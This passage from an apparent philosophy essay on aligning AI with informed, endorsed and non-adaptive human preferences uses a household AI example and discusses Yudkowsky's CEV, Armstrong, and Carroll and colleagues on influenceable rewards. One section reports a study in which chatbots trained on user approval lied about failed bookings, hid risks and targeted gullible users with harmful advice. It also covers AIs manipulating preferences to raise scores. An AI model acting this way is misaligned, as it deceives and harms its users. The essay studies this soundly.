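David Velleman's objection to Brandt applies even to small corrections. Brandt asks people to picture the facts vividly, but different vivid presentations of the same facts can have different effects on what people want. The AI could show Ben a table of his monthly losses, or remind him of the night he had to borrow his rent from Ana. Both are accurate, but one may put him off poker while the other does not. Using every possible presentation would not solve the problem, since their order and emphasis could also affect him. A defender of Brandt can answer that some presentations are plainly worse than others, such as those that leave out half the consequences.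 Excluding these narrows the range of results but does not always leave only one.

### Heath's charge that the filter threatens liberty

The economist Will Carrington Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that Harsanyi cannot correct preferences without violating his own principle that a moral observer should judge each person's situation by that person's own tastes. Heath agrees that an observer, Peter, can imagine being Paul. But once Harsanyi distinguishes reasonable preferences from unreasonable ones, there are several versions of Paul, and Heath thinks Peter can choose which one to imagine being only by applying his own standards. Heath also asks how much reflection is enough and who decides which information is relevant.

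Heath adds that Harsanyi's definition is circular, because it describes true preferences as those that require acts in line with true preferences. This looks like a misreading, since in the passage Heath quotes, Harsanyi defines true preferences by reflection and information, and then says that moral rules should require acts in line with them.

The charge about outside standards is stronger, and Harsanyi later conceded part of it. An observer has no direct access to the correct facts, so he must rely on the best information he has, which may be wrong. Two observers with different information will therefore disagree about what a third person's informed preferences are. Harsanyi also says that a person who estimates his own informed preferences will always arrive at the preferences he already has, since he forms both from the same beliefs. That goes too far, because Ron may realise that his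 doctor knows more than he does and accept her judgement before he has learned the facts himself. But it explains why Ben and the AI could each sincerely claim to speak for the informed Ben.

Heath's other worry is coercion. In the Bible, King Ahab offers Naboth money or better land for his vineyard, and Naboth refuses. Heath quotes the libertarian Robert Andelson, who says that the offer was fair but that Naboth had a right to be irrational. Heath asks whether Harsanyi's society would force people like Naboth to sell, make them buy sensible insurance, or send them to the dentist twice a year.

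In his later paper, Harsanyi answers this by distinguishing what is good for a person from what others may do about it. He thinks coercion is justified only when people would otherwise do utterly intolerable damage to themselves or seriously harm innocent bystanders. But in general people may refuse to help. For example, they have no duty to buy an alcoholic another drink, but they have no right to use force to stop him from drinking.

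This protects Naboth, but it protects people less well from an AI. If a friend refuses to play poker, Ben can find another game, but he can't if the refusal comes from the AI that picks the evening for all three. And Harsanyi's limit on coercion comes from a moral code of rights and duties, which he holds alongside his account of what is good for people. An AI whose only objective is to satisfy informed preferences would have no such code unless its designers added one. Without one, it would respect Ben's liberty only as far as it estimated that an informed Ben would want it to.

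### Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the idea of informed preferences to humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky asked what goal to give an AI powerful enough to determine the future, and he did not trust any group of programmers to write down the right moral principles. His proposal, usually called CEV, is that the AI should work out what people would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agree.

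Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. To find someone's volition, the AI would start from a detailed model of that person's mind and predict how his wishes would change if he knew more, thought faster, were more like the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further in the company of other people. Yudkowsky includes the last condition because people influence one another, and a prediction of how someone would develop alone in a cell would miss this.

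The prediction can go wrong in several ways, and Yudkowsky proposes three measures to keep track of them:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has some spread.
- Muddle is how far a person's wishes contradict each other. Fred is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one but would complain if he had none.
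- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, so the distance is short. At long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI acts on wishes that cohere, meaning that many people's volitions share them. Coherence increases when more people share a wish and when they hold it more strongly and steadily. It falls when others disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky says a clear, strong preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so he does not want a simple majority vote.

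Where people's wishes diverge, or depend on decisions humanity has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely", for example with the AI calling a programmer or shutting itself down.

Yudkowsky also requires less agreement for preventing something than for bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. In the household, the three extrapolated volitions might agree only that nobody should gamble away the rent. The AI would then rule out high stakes and leave the choice of evening to Ana, Ben and Chloe.

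He had doubts about these rules before he finished the paper. He came to see CEV mainly as a starting procedure for finding out what procedure people would want in its place, and he worried that built-in compromises would make it too hard to replace. For the same reason, he did not have the AI serve each person's volition separately. A collective procedure could hand control to individuals, but he thought an individual one could never be changed back, so any mistake in how it divided people up would be permanent.

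### Doubts about CEV

The paper raises a serious objection to its own proposal. Perhaps only 20 percent of people would be kind when extrapolated, and the other 80 percent might let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings, or vote to exclude the kind minority altogether. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility". He still refuses to write a list of rights into the starting procedure, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong.

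Yudkowsky suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI, with no power to steer it. This would help if the outcome were plainly monstrous, but he points out that a good future might also horrify people today, much as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans from 1800. The judge's horror would therefore not be enough to show that the outcome was bad.

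Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he might scrap CEV the following year. He did not, but in 2022 he wrote that it was far too complicated a target for a first attempt at advanced AI. People still discuss it as a possible eventual goal for such an AI. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page last edited in April 2026, presents it as an argument against programming an AI with what people merely think they want.

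Critics have asked whether people's extrapolated wishes would still be their own. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical simulation will end. The scientist knows more, but her wish is hardly a corrected version of his. Learning has given her new things to want, and a different education would have given her others. People also differ in how they pursue wisdom, since one person who wants to become wiser will go to church and another will read philosophy. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should take its idea of wisdom from the person, by working out what he would count as wiser if he knew more and thought faster. That avoids imposing the programmers' idea of wisdom, but what he would count as wiser could still depend on what he learns first.

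Sobel's objections also apply to CEV, though perhaps with less force. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that philosophers such as Railton were trying to say what a person's good is, while CEV is only meant to find a good approximation to it. An approximation can still be good even if no perfect adviser could exist. But it has to be accurate enough to act on, and the effects of order and presentation make that harder.

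### What an AI can estimate, and how mistakes would show

Nobody has the detailed models of individual minds that CEV calls for, and nobody could check its long-distance predictions. Present-day AI systems can attempt short-distance corrections. A chatbot can notice that a request rests on a false belief, such as Ron's about his medicine, and say so. It can also report what people with relevant experience tend to prefer. Yudkowsky would have human helpers go no further. In his view, they should accept Fred's decision if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. Yudkowsky thought a far more capable AI would need different precautions. Today's systems have flattered users and endorsed their false beliefs, so they seem to have earned no more trust than human helpers.

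An AI can test a short-distance correction by recording a prediction before it tells the person anything. The household AI might predict that Ben will lower poker from 10 to 6 when he sees his bank statements, then show them to him and ask him to rate it again. If he still says 10 a week later, the prediction was wrong. Developers could compare such predictions with many users' answers and check whether the errors lean towards what the average person likes or towards what the AI recommended. They could also present the same facts in different ways. If Ben gives poker a 6 after seeing a table of losses and a 9 after reading an account of the same year, the difference is a measure of how much the presentation affected his rating.

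Asking Ben can also show that the AI has its facts wrong. He might explain that $2,000 of the missing money was a loan to Chloe, which would make poker look much less expensive. An AI that silently replaced his preference with its estimate would never find this out. But a person's agreement is weak evidence when the AI has misled him, as with the users who kept believing a conspiracy theory after Claude had confirmed it. In those cases someone has to check the facts independently.

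None of these checks works when the hypothetical Ben is very different from the actual one, since nobody can ask a Ben who has lived all his possible lives whether the AI guessed correctly. They also do not help if Ben reads the statements, agrees with every figure and still gives poker a 10, but says he wishes he could stop wanting to play.

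## Asking which preferences a person endorses

If Ben knows what poker costs him and still wants to play, but wishes he didn't want to, the AI has no false belief to correct. It can still consider whether he endorses his preference. A person endorses a preference if, on reflection, they want to have it and to act on it. Several philosophers have argued that endorsed preferences are more truly a person's own than cravings and habits.

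### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known version of this idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is for something ordinary, such as a snack or a game of cards. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him.

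Frankfurt contrasts the unwilling addict with two other addicts. The wanton has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. All three take the drug, so an AI that only watches their choices cannot tell them apart.

*Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of his account, distinguishes freedom of action, the ability to do what one wants, from freedom of the will, the ability to have the desires one wants to have. An AI that fetches the drug for the unwilling addict increases his freedom of action but not his freedom of the will.

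People have no view on whether they want to have most of their minor preferences. Ana, for example, likes tea better than coffee and has never considered whether she wants to. If an AI counted only the preferences that people had examined and approved, it would discard most of what they want. It seems better to count a preference by default and discount it if the person disowns it.

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis proposes that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. As Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*, these are conditions in which a person imagines the thing as fully as possible, and Lewis takes valuing a thing to be a second-order desire, the desire to desire it. Ben therefore desires poker without valuing it. Who "we" are depends on how far people agree under ideal conditions. In the extreme case, someone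 who calls a thing valuable speaks only for himself.

An AI that used Lewis's account would have to find out why Ben wants to stop wanting poker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire points out that Lewis needs second-order desires that people hold for their own sake, while many are only means to something else. In its example, someone woken by a drunk in the street wants to yell at him, but wants not to act on that urge because he doesn't want the drunk to throw rocks at his window. Similarly, Ben may wish he didn't want poker only because Ana complains about it, and the wish would then disappear if she moved out. He may also not have the wish at all, and say he does because he thinks a decent person would.

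### Two tests that can disagree

Ben's preference for poker is informed but unendorsed. A preference can also be endorsed but ill-informed. Suppose Ana wants to revise until four in the morning before her exam. She is proud of this and would think less of herself if she preferred to sleep, but she wrongly believes that losing a night's sleep will not affect her marks.

Lewis's definition combines the two tests by counting what a person would want to want after imagining the thing well. However, vivid imagination might not correct Ana, who could picture a night of revision perfectly and still be wrong about how it would affect her marks. The AI would do better to tell her what is known about sleep and exams before asking whether she still admires her plan, because if it asked first, it would learn only what she thinks of a plan she has misunderstood.

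### Armstrong's proposal to combine preferences and meta-preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want, has proposed a way to combine a person's basic preferences and meta-preferences into one utility function. He starts with small, partial preferences in the person's own mental models. A basic preference is any judgement in those models that one outcome is better than another, that an action was a mistake, or that some behaviour is foolish. A meta-preference is a preference about preferences, or about how to combine them.

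The AI would collect these judgements only from "reasonable" situations, whether real or hypothetical. For example, Mrs X wanted sushi when she walked past a restaurant, and Mr Y would have wanted some if he had taken the same street. Armstrong discards judgements from stranger situations because drugs or brain surgery could make people endorse almost anything. He also excludes the wishes that Yudkowsky's extrapolation would produce, because a person who has grown wiser for centuries in a simulation is not in a normal situation. He makes an exception for people who already want the AI to follow their extrapolated wishes.

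The AI then weights each preference by its intensity, adjusts the weights to fit the person's meta-preferences, and adds everything up. Suppose 3 of Ben's 10 points for poker come from the company and 7 from the pull of gambling. If the AI reduces the weight on gambling to *w* because Ben wishes to stop, poker scores 3 + 7*w* for him and 10 + 7*w* for the household. The party scores 16, so it wins if *w* is below 6/7 (about 0.86), which even a fairly mild wish to stop would achieve.

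Armstrong thinks simple addition works badly for some preferences, especially those about the kind of person one wants to be. For these he suggests a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on whichever preference is least satisfied. One common formula for two scores *a* and *b* is −ln(e^−*a* + e^−*b*). Suppose someone's wish to be honest scores 2 and her wish to be successful scores 8. Two more points of success leave the result at about 2.0, while two more points of honesty raise it to about 4.0. Under addition, either change would raise the total by 2.

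Strong meta-preferences can also change how preferences are combined. Armstrong compares his starting choices to a rough design for a racing car that an AI will later improve. He wants the result to be a utility function because it is less likely to drift than conflicting preferences are. He aims for an adequate outcome because he doubts that a best one exists.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about alignment, objected that the proposal takes a side in a debate about the nature of morality. Armstrong assumes there is no moral truth for people's values to match. If there is one, and most people's values do not match it, an AI that builds the future around those values could produce a terrible outcome.

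Dai also objects that many people's meta-preferences seem terrible. For example, someone may be sure that doubt is a weakness and want to drop any preference she got from a book or a stranger. Dai would worry less if the AI used the meta-preferences of a careful philosopher such as William MacAskill. But MacAskill works out his values by doing philosophy, so an AI that followed his meta-preferences correctly would have to learn to do philosophy well, and nobody knows how to teach it that.

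Armstrong replied that he would give ordinary preferences more weight in such cases and that he was working on the problem of ignorant but confident meta-preferences. He said he would defer to a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but the more he worked on the idea of moral truth, the less coherent he found it. Another participant defended him by pointing out that people will eventually have to hand over to some procedure without ever being certain that it is the right one.

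That is true, but it matters how easily people can change the procedure afterwards. Dai worries that competition between developers will lead them to lock in human values before anyone has thought them through, and Armstrong's preference for stable utility functions makes this problem worse. A utility function that an AI built in 1800 from the sincere meta-preferences of slave owners would also have been stable.

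Another critic doubted that the AI would find the right preferences to begin with. The concepts that best predict human behaviour may not be the ones people use to think about their lives. An AI that looked for values in its most accurate model of a person might conclude that he wants to emit carbon dioxide, since he does so with every breath.

### How often to ask, and in what order

Suppose Ben wishes he did not want to play poker. The AI could ask whether he endorses that wish. He might answer that it comes from his father, who thought all games were sinful, and that he would rather be free of the wish. The AI could then ask whether he endorses this answer, and so on without end.

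Frankfurt replied that a person can identify decisively with one of his desires, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels of desire, leaving nothing further to ask. Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and being about another desire does not give it authority. Watson has a point, but an AI doesn't need a theory of what gives a desire authority. It can stop asking when further questions no longer change the answer.

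Asking which preferences a person endorses does not help if their second-order desires conflict. In *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, Levine imagines someone who wishes he were more conservative, also wishes he were more radical, and cannot decide between the two. Frankfurt thought that a severe enough conflict of this kind "destroys him as a person", because he becomes a bystander to whatever moves him. That seems too strong for someone with mixed feelings about politics, but this person still has no settled view for an AI to follow.

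The order in which a person reflects on their preferences can also affect which ones they endorse. Suppose Ben wants to be careful and not ruled by thrills, and also wants to be spontaneous and not ruled by worries about money. If he starts by reflecting on carefulness, he may see his wish for spontaneity as childish and drop it, but if he starts with spontaneity, he may decide his wish to be careful is just timidity. Either way, he ends up with preferences he endorses at every level, and he would pity the version of himself who had started with the other.

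Armstrong's method weighs all the wishes at once, so it needs no starting point. But it requires a measure of how intense each wish is, and that may depend on what Ben was thinking about when the AI asked. A more cautious AI could ask him the questions in both orders, on different days, and treat as endorsed only what he says both times. For example, he might say both times that he should pay his rent before he plays.

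### Preferences that people form when they have few options

A person can consistently endorse a preference that is the product of a bad situation. Suppose Chloe uses a wheelchair and used to love concerts, but the only hall in town has stairs. After a few years she says that concerts are noisy and overpriced, and that she is glad to have outgrown them. The AI asks her twice, changing the order of its questions, and gets the same answer, so it never suggests a concert or looks for a hall with a lift.

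Jon Elster named this pattern after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983) he describes an adaptive preference as one that adjusts to what is possible without the person noticing. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might, and from learning by experience. Someone who found concerts dull after trying them will still find them dull if a lift is installed, while an adaptive preference may reverse as soon as the option returns.

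An AI can test this by offering Chloe a concert she can get to and seeing whether she still says no. But many options are too expensive to create just for a test, and some people have adapted for so long that an offer alone would not change their minds.

Martha Nussbaum proposes that we stop relying on preferences for the most important things. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for decades. The kiln promoted men to better-paid work but never women, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum argues that governments should guarantee everyone a list of central capabilities, such as health, bodily safety, education and some control over one's work, whether or not people ask for them. People remain free not to use a capability, as when someone with enough food chooses to fast.

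Serene Khader thinks outsiders too readily assume such people have lost the ability to judge for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) she argues that many seemingly adaptive preferences are sensible compromises. A woman who gives the best food to her husband may care a great deal about her own health but depend on his goodwill for her safety. Telling her to value herself more would not address her problem, which is that she lacks better options. Khader wants development workers to discuss people's goals with them and to plan any change together.

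An AI could follow Nussbaum by keeping certain options open for everyone, and Khader by asking what someone gains from a preference before trying to change it. The two approaches are compatible, and Khader's makes the AI less likely to insult the people it is trying to help. But both need a standard beyond people's preferences. Nussbaum uses her list of central capabilities, and Khader uses an idea of basic human flourishing to decide which preferences to look into. Anyone who takes adaptive preferences seriously has to accept some standard of this kind.

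### When the AI changes what people want

Chloe adapted to a building that nobody designed to change her mind. But an AI that scores higher when people are satisfied has an incentive to change their minds, as Russell warned. In the household, the party scores 16. If the AI spent two weeks persuading Ana that exams don't matter, and she came to give the party a 7 instead of a 1, it would score 22. The party would be no better, but it would score higher than any plan could with the three people's current preferences.

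Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of a decision process has a single reward function, which scores the AI's actions. They add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

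The main example is Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea at first and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it keeps growing. An AI that adds up Bob's judgements as he makes them will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

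Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement the AI should maximise.

| Whose judgement counts | Reason for choosing it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The self at each moment | That self lives through the moment | The AI gains by creating selves who are easier to please |
| The final self | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections to the influence count for nothing |
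| The initial self | Later changes of mind cannot raise the score | It can lock in early preferences and make later selves miserable |
| The selves who would have existed without the AI | People can develop in their own way | The AI cannot help people improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| The self at each moment, with a ban on altering how people develop | The AI cannot steer anyone | The AI can often do nothing at all |
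| The present self, one step ahead | The AI does not plan for future selves | Quick tricks still work, and the AI is less capable |
| One self chosen as correct | An idealised self might judge best | Somebody must choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| Every possible self, each with a veto | No self is worse off than without the AI | The selves may agree only on inaction |

Judging by the initial self won't protect Bob if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences. The AI will work to keep him one, and will convert him back if he ever changes his mind. Asking him again every year may not help, since the converted Bob will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of a therapy chatbot that learns its goals from a patient who, at the time, endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. These are single-person cases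 of Dai's worry about immature values.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also give the AI a reason to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he never pursues it. His AI could motivate him to pursue it, but as a poet he would hate his life and score it at −10 at every step. An AI that serves the original Derek's preferences still makes him become a poet and remain one.

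A shorter planning horizon stops the AI from converting Bob but leaves other problems. A system that looks only one step ahead has the strongest incentive to use clickbait, which wins a click now but loses trust later. Planning further ahead removes that incentive but creates others. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, where a change of mind is irreversible and raises the average score afterwards, causing that change is always worthwhile for the AI if its horizon is long enough. This holds even if causing the change lowers the score at first and the later gain per step is tiny, because the initial loss happens only once.

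Their own proposal, the veto, allows any influence that every possible self would accept over the AI doing nothing. Among the permitted plans, the AI picks one that cannot be improved for one self without making another worse off. The veto would let a tutor teach a pupil if even the pupil's uneducated self would welcome it. But Bob's two selves agree on nothing, so the AI has to leave him alone.

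The same numbers can also describe very different events. Suppose they described a boy who hates his first piano lesson and later loves to play. Most people would want the AI to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to tell good influence from bad. This seems right, and it means that someone will still have to judge how the change came about, whatever formula is chosen.

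The examples are deliberately simple, and the model assumes that the AI knows every reward function and how each action would change it. Real systems know much less, which makes the problem harder. The model also has no direct way to represent what a person thinks about changing, as opposed to what he thinks about each outcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this, which would let Bob say in advance that he does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. But the converted Bob would also have an opinion about the change, and someone would still have to decide which opinion should count.

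### Training a chatbot on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this happens with language models. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it to favour answers that earned a thumbs-up over those that earned a thumbs-down. Other language models played the users who rated its answers.

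In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers had set up the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. These harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

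The most worrying result came from therapy-style conversations. The researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging behaviour such as drug use or violence. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would hardly show this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

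Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75 percent of the data, though it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying but steered people away from booking, which is harder to catch. When Williams and colleagues let a model trained on the therapy conversations write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

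The obvious weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting in which harmful choices turn out well is unrealistic, but argue that the 2 percent result makes this less important, since a company with millions of users probably has some who reward bad advice. The descriptions of gameable users often hinted that they were gullible, which made them easier to identify, but the model still targeted them when the researchers removed those hints. Larger models, up to Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make the problem worse.

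Less direct evidence from real people supports the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. Five months after Williams and colleagues published their results, OpenAI released and withdrew a GPT-4o update that had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still tended to rate those conversations favourably. These users resemble the converted Bob, whose approval results from the AI's influence.

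### Whether approval counts if the AI produced it

Ignoring every endorsement that an AI helped to bring about would be too strict. People are often grateful for tastes and values they got from a teacher, a friend or a therapist, and an AI tutor that left its pupils' preferences exactly as they were would be a poor tutor. The difficulty is to distinguish these cases from Bob's without just asking the person afterwards.

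Whether the person asked for the change beforehand is relevant. If Ben asks the AI to help him lose interest in poker, and six months later he is glad to have lost it, he endorsed the change both before and after it happened. But an earlier request is not always decisive. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. The assistant could reasonably remind her of what she said and then do as she asks, since nothing suggests that it caused her to change her mind. If it had spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health because that improved its ratings, her new request would be much weaker evidence of what she wants.

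Another useful test is whether a person still endorses a preference after learning what led them to endorse it. Ana might lose her enthusiasm for the party if she learned that the AI had played down the importance of her exam to raise its own score. If she stayed enthusiastic, that would be some evidence in favour of her preference, but not much, because the converted Bob might well thank his AI for showing him the truth.

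Developers can avoid some of this by separating how the AI treats people from what they reward it for in training. If Ana now wants to go to the party, the AI should take her wish seriously, because she is an adult and can decide how to spend her evening. But developers should not reward the AI for her new enthusiasm unless she asked for the change, since otherwise it learns to change what people want. To apply this rule, they need to estimate what she would have wanted without the AI, for example by looking at similar people who did not use it. Such comparisons become harder to make as daily AI use spreads.

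The rule works best for someone like Ben, who disliked his preference before the AI did anything about it. If he gambled willingly, he would never ask for help, and the AI would have no earlier objection of his to act on.

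## Preferences that damage the person who holds them

Someone who gambles willingly can still lose his rent money. Ben could give poker a 10 and lose money at it for several very different reasons, and whether the household AI should do anything about this depends on why he plays.

| Why Ben asks for poker | What is going on | What the AI should probably do |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake about facts | He thinks he breaks even | Show him the figures and ask again |
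| A compulsion he disowns | He knows the cost and wishes he could stop | Help him stop, on terms he has agreed to |
| A settled choice of risk | He knows the cost, can afford it and thinks the fun is worth it | Leave his score alone |
| A sacrifice for someone else | Poker bores him, but his lonely brother loves it | Let him do it, without recording it as a treat for Ben |

An AI would treat all four cases alike if it lowered Ben's score whenever it expected him to lose money, or if it looked only at what he chose.

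### How getting what one wants can make life worse

Philosophers call a desire defective if satisfying it does not make the person better off. Many think such desires refute the theory that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they actually want, so some replace actual preferences with informed ones. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) argues that the theory based on actual preferences survives. In his version, the welfare in a life is the sum of the person's satisfied desires minus the sum of their frustrated ones, with each desire weighted by its strength. He counts only desires for things that people want for their own sake.

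One of Heathwood's examples is a thirsty man who drinks from a river without knowing it is polluted. Heathwood says that quenching his thirst is good for him in itself, because until he falls ill he is better off than if he had stayed thirsty. But it is bad for him all things considered, because the illness frustrates many of his other desires. The same is true of someone who avoids the dentist out of fear, knowing he will suffer for it later.

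Suppose playing poker tonight satisfies a desire of Ben's with strength 10, but the money he loses frustrates three later desires, with strengths 4, 5 and 6. The total is 10 − 15 = −5, so poker is bad for him by the standard of his actual desires. To work this out in advance, the AI has to forecast what Ben will want next month. That forecast is easier to check than a claim about what he would want if he were perfectly informed, because the AI can later observe what he does want.

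An AI that took this approach as its goal would favour converting Bob to conspiracy theories, as in Carroll and colleagues' example. Heathwood's treatment of advertising has the same problem. If a man buys a gadget because of a late-night infomercial and no longer wants it when it arrives, Heathwood says he has gained nothing, because he must still have the desire when it is met. If he is still pleased with the gadget, he has gained, and Heathwood defends this as the anti-paternalistic answer. That seems fair to the man, but the same rule would reward an AI for creating any desire it could go on satisfying.

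Heathwood also considers a man who feels guilty about past crimes and takes a dull, exhausting job to punish himself. Every bored hour frustrates his desire to be doing something else. His desire to be badly off is satisfied only if these frustrations outweigh that satisfaction. This leads to a paradox when the desire is stronger than the frustrations combined. If the frustrations come to −6 and the desire has strength 10, satisfying it would bring his total to +4. He would then no longer be badly off, so the desire would not be satisfied and his total would return to −6, which would satisfy the desire again. Heathwood replies that a similar paradox arises on any theory of welfare for someone who wants his own desires frustrated. That may answer the objection to his theory, but an AI that adds up scores still needs a rule for people who want to be badly off.

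Compulsions raise a different difficulty, because a strong urge may not be a strong desire in the sense relevant to welfare. Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that the distinction matters for welfare. A gambler who feels driven to play but no longer finds anything appealing about it may gain very little by playing. Ben is a harder case, because he rated poker 8 out of 10 while playing and 2 the next morning. He seems to be attracted to the game and to disown the attraction afterwards.

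Some philosophers would add a test that doesn't depend on the person's own views. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* discusses theories on which something is good for a person only if it has objective value and the person approves of it. These theories can therefore disregard desires for worthless things. An AI built on such a theory would need a list of what is worthwhile, and Ben could reasonably ask who decided what belongs on it.

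### Making room for self-sacrifice

If everything a person prefers is good for her, she can never knowingly sacrifice her own welfare. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or give your career an important boost. Someone could choose the forest without thinking it will benefit her more than the career boost would. But a theory that infers her welfare directly from her choice implies that saving the forest will benefit her more.

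Sobel shows that this mistake also penalises considerate people. Iago and Desdemona are dividing a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would also like all of it, but she asks for half because she thinks an even split would be fair. An arbiter who treats both requests as self-interest and chooses the midpoint gives Iago three-quarters. If Desdemona accepts the arbiter's method as her idea of fairness, she now asks for that division, and the next compromise gives Iago seven-eighths. Repeating the process leaves her with almost nothing. Her concern for Iago counts once when she makes her request and again when the arbiter combines it with his.

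Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replies that a desire theory can allow for self-sacrifice if it compares lives by adding up the satisfied and frustrated desires a person would have within each one, rather than by which life she prefers now. A father might then choose to give up decades of a good life so that his sons can go to college, even though the life he gave up would, on this theory, have been better for him.

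Alice is a harder case for this reply. She spends Friday night volunteering at a soup kitchen when she could have gone dancing. She stays all evening, so she seems to want to be there more than at the disco, and to have sacrificed nothing. Heathwood points out that this comparison uses the wrong desires. At the disco she would have wanted to hear the next song and to keep dancing with her partner, and those desires might have been stronger than any she had at the soup kitchen. An AI that observes only the evening she chose cannot observe the desires she would have had at the disco.

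Heathwood shows that self-sacrifice is possible on his theory, but his reply does not get Desdemona her share of the cake. Her desire for fairness still counts as part of her welfare, so an arbiter who adds up welfare counts her concern for Iago twice. Sobel's remedy, which he calls the autonomy principle, is to let people decide which of their concerns to put forward once they know how the procedure will combine them. When friends are choosing a film, "I'd like to see this one" can mean that the group should see it, or it can be the speaker's vote, with the decision left to the majority. Desdemona answered as though she were dividing the cake herself. If she had known that the arbiter would look after fairness, she could honestly have asked for more.

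The principle also stops an AI from considering only people's self-interest. Sobel imagines a customer who orders a salad. The waiter asks what she would want if health were no concern, and when she says ice cream, he brings her that instead. He has served one of her preferences, but not the one she chose to act on. Similarly, if Ben wants to host poker for his brother, the AI should not cancel the game because Ben would enjoy the party more. Sobel acknowledges that people who know how the procedure works can exaggerate.

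It would help if the AI could tell which preferences are for a person's own benefit. The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed counting only those whose satisfaction logically requires the person to exist at the time. Sobel objects that keeping a promise requires this too, though people often keep promises at their own expense. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, instead asks for whose sake a person wants something. A parent can want her child to win an award for the child's sake or for her own. A chatbot could ask people whose sake they have in mind, though not all of them would know.

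A person is also allowed to do things to herself that nobody else is allowed to do to her. Sider's *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice* (1993) accepts that people's obligations to themselves differ from their obligations to others, and that traditional utilitarianism does not account for the difference. For example, Ana may give up her quiet evening to please Chloe, but an AI that only compares totals cannot distinguish her choice from someone else taking the evening from her.

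### When others may step in

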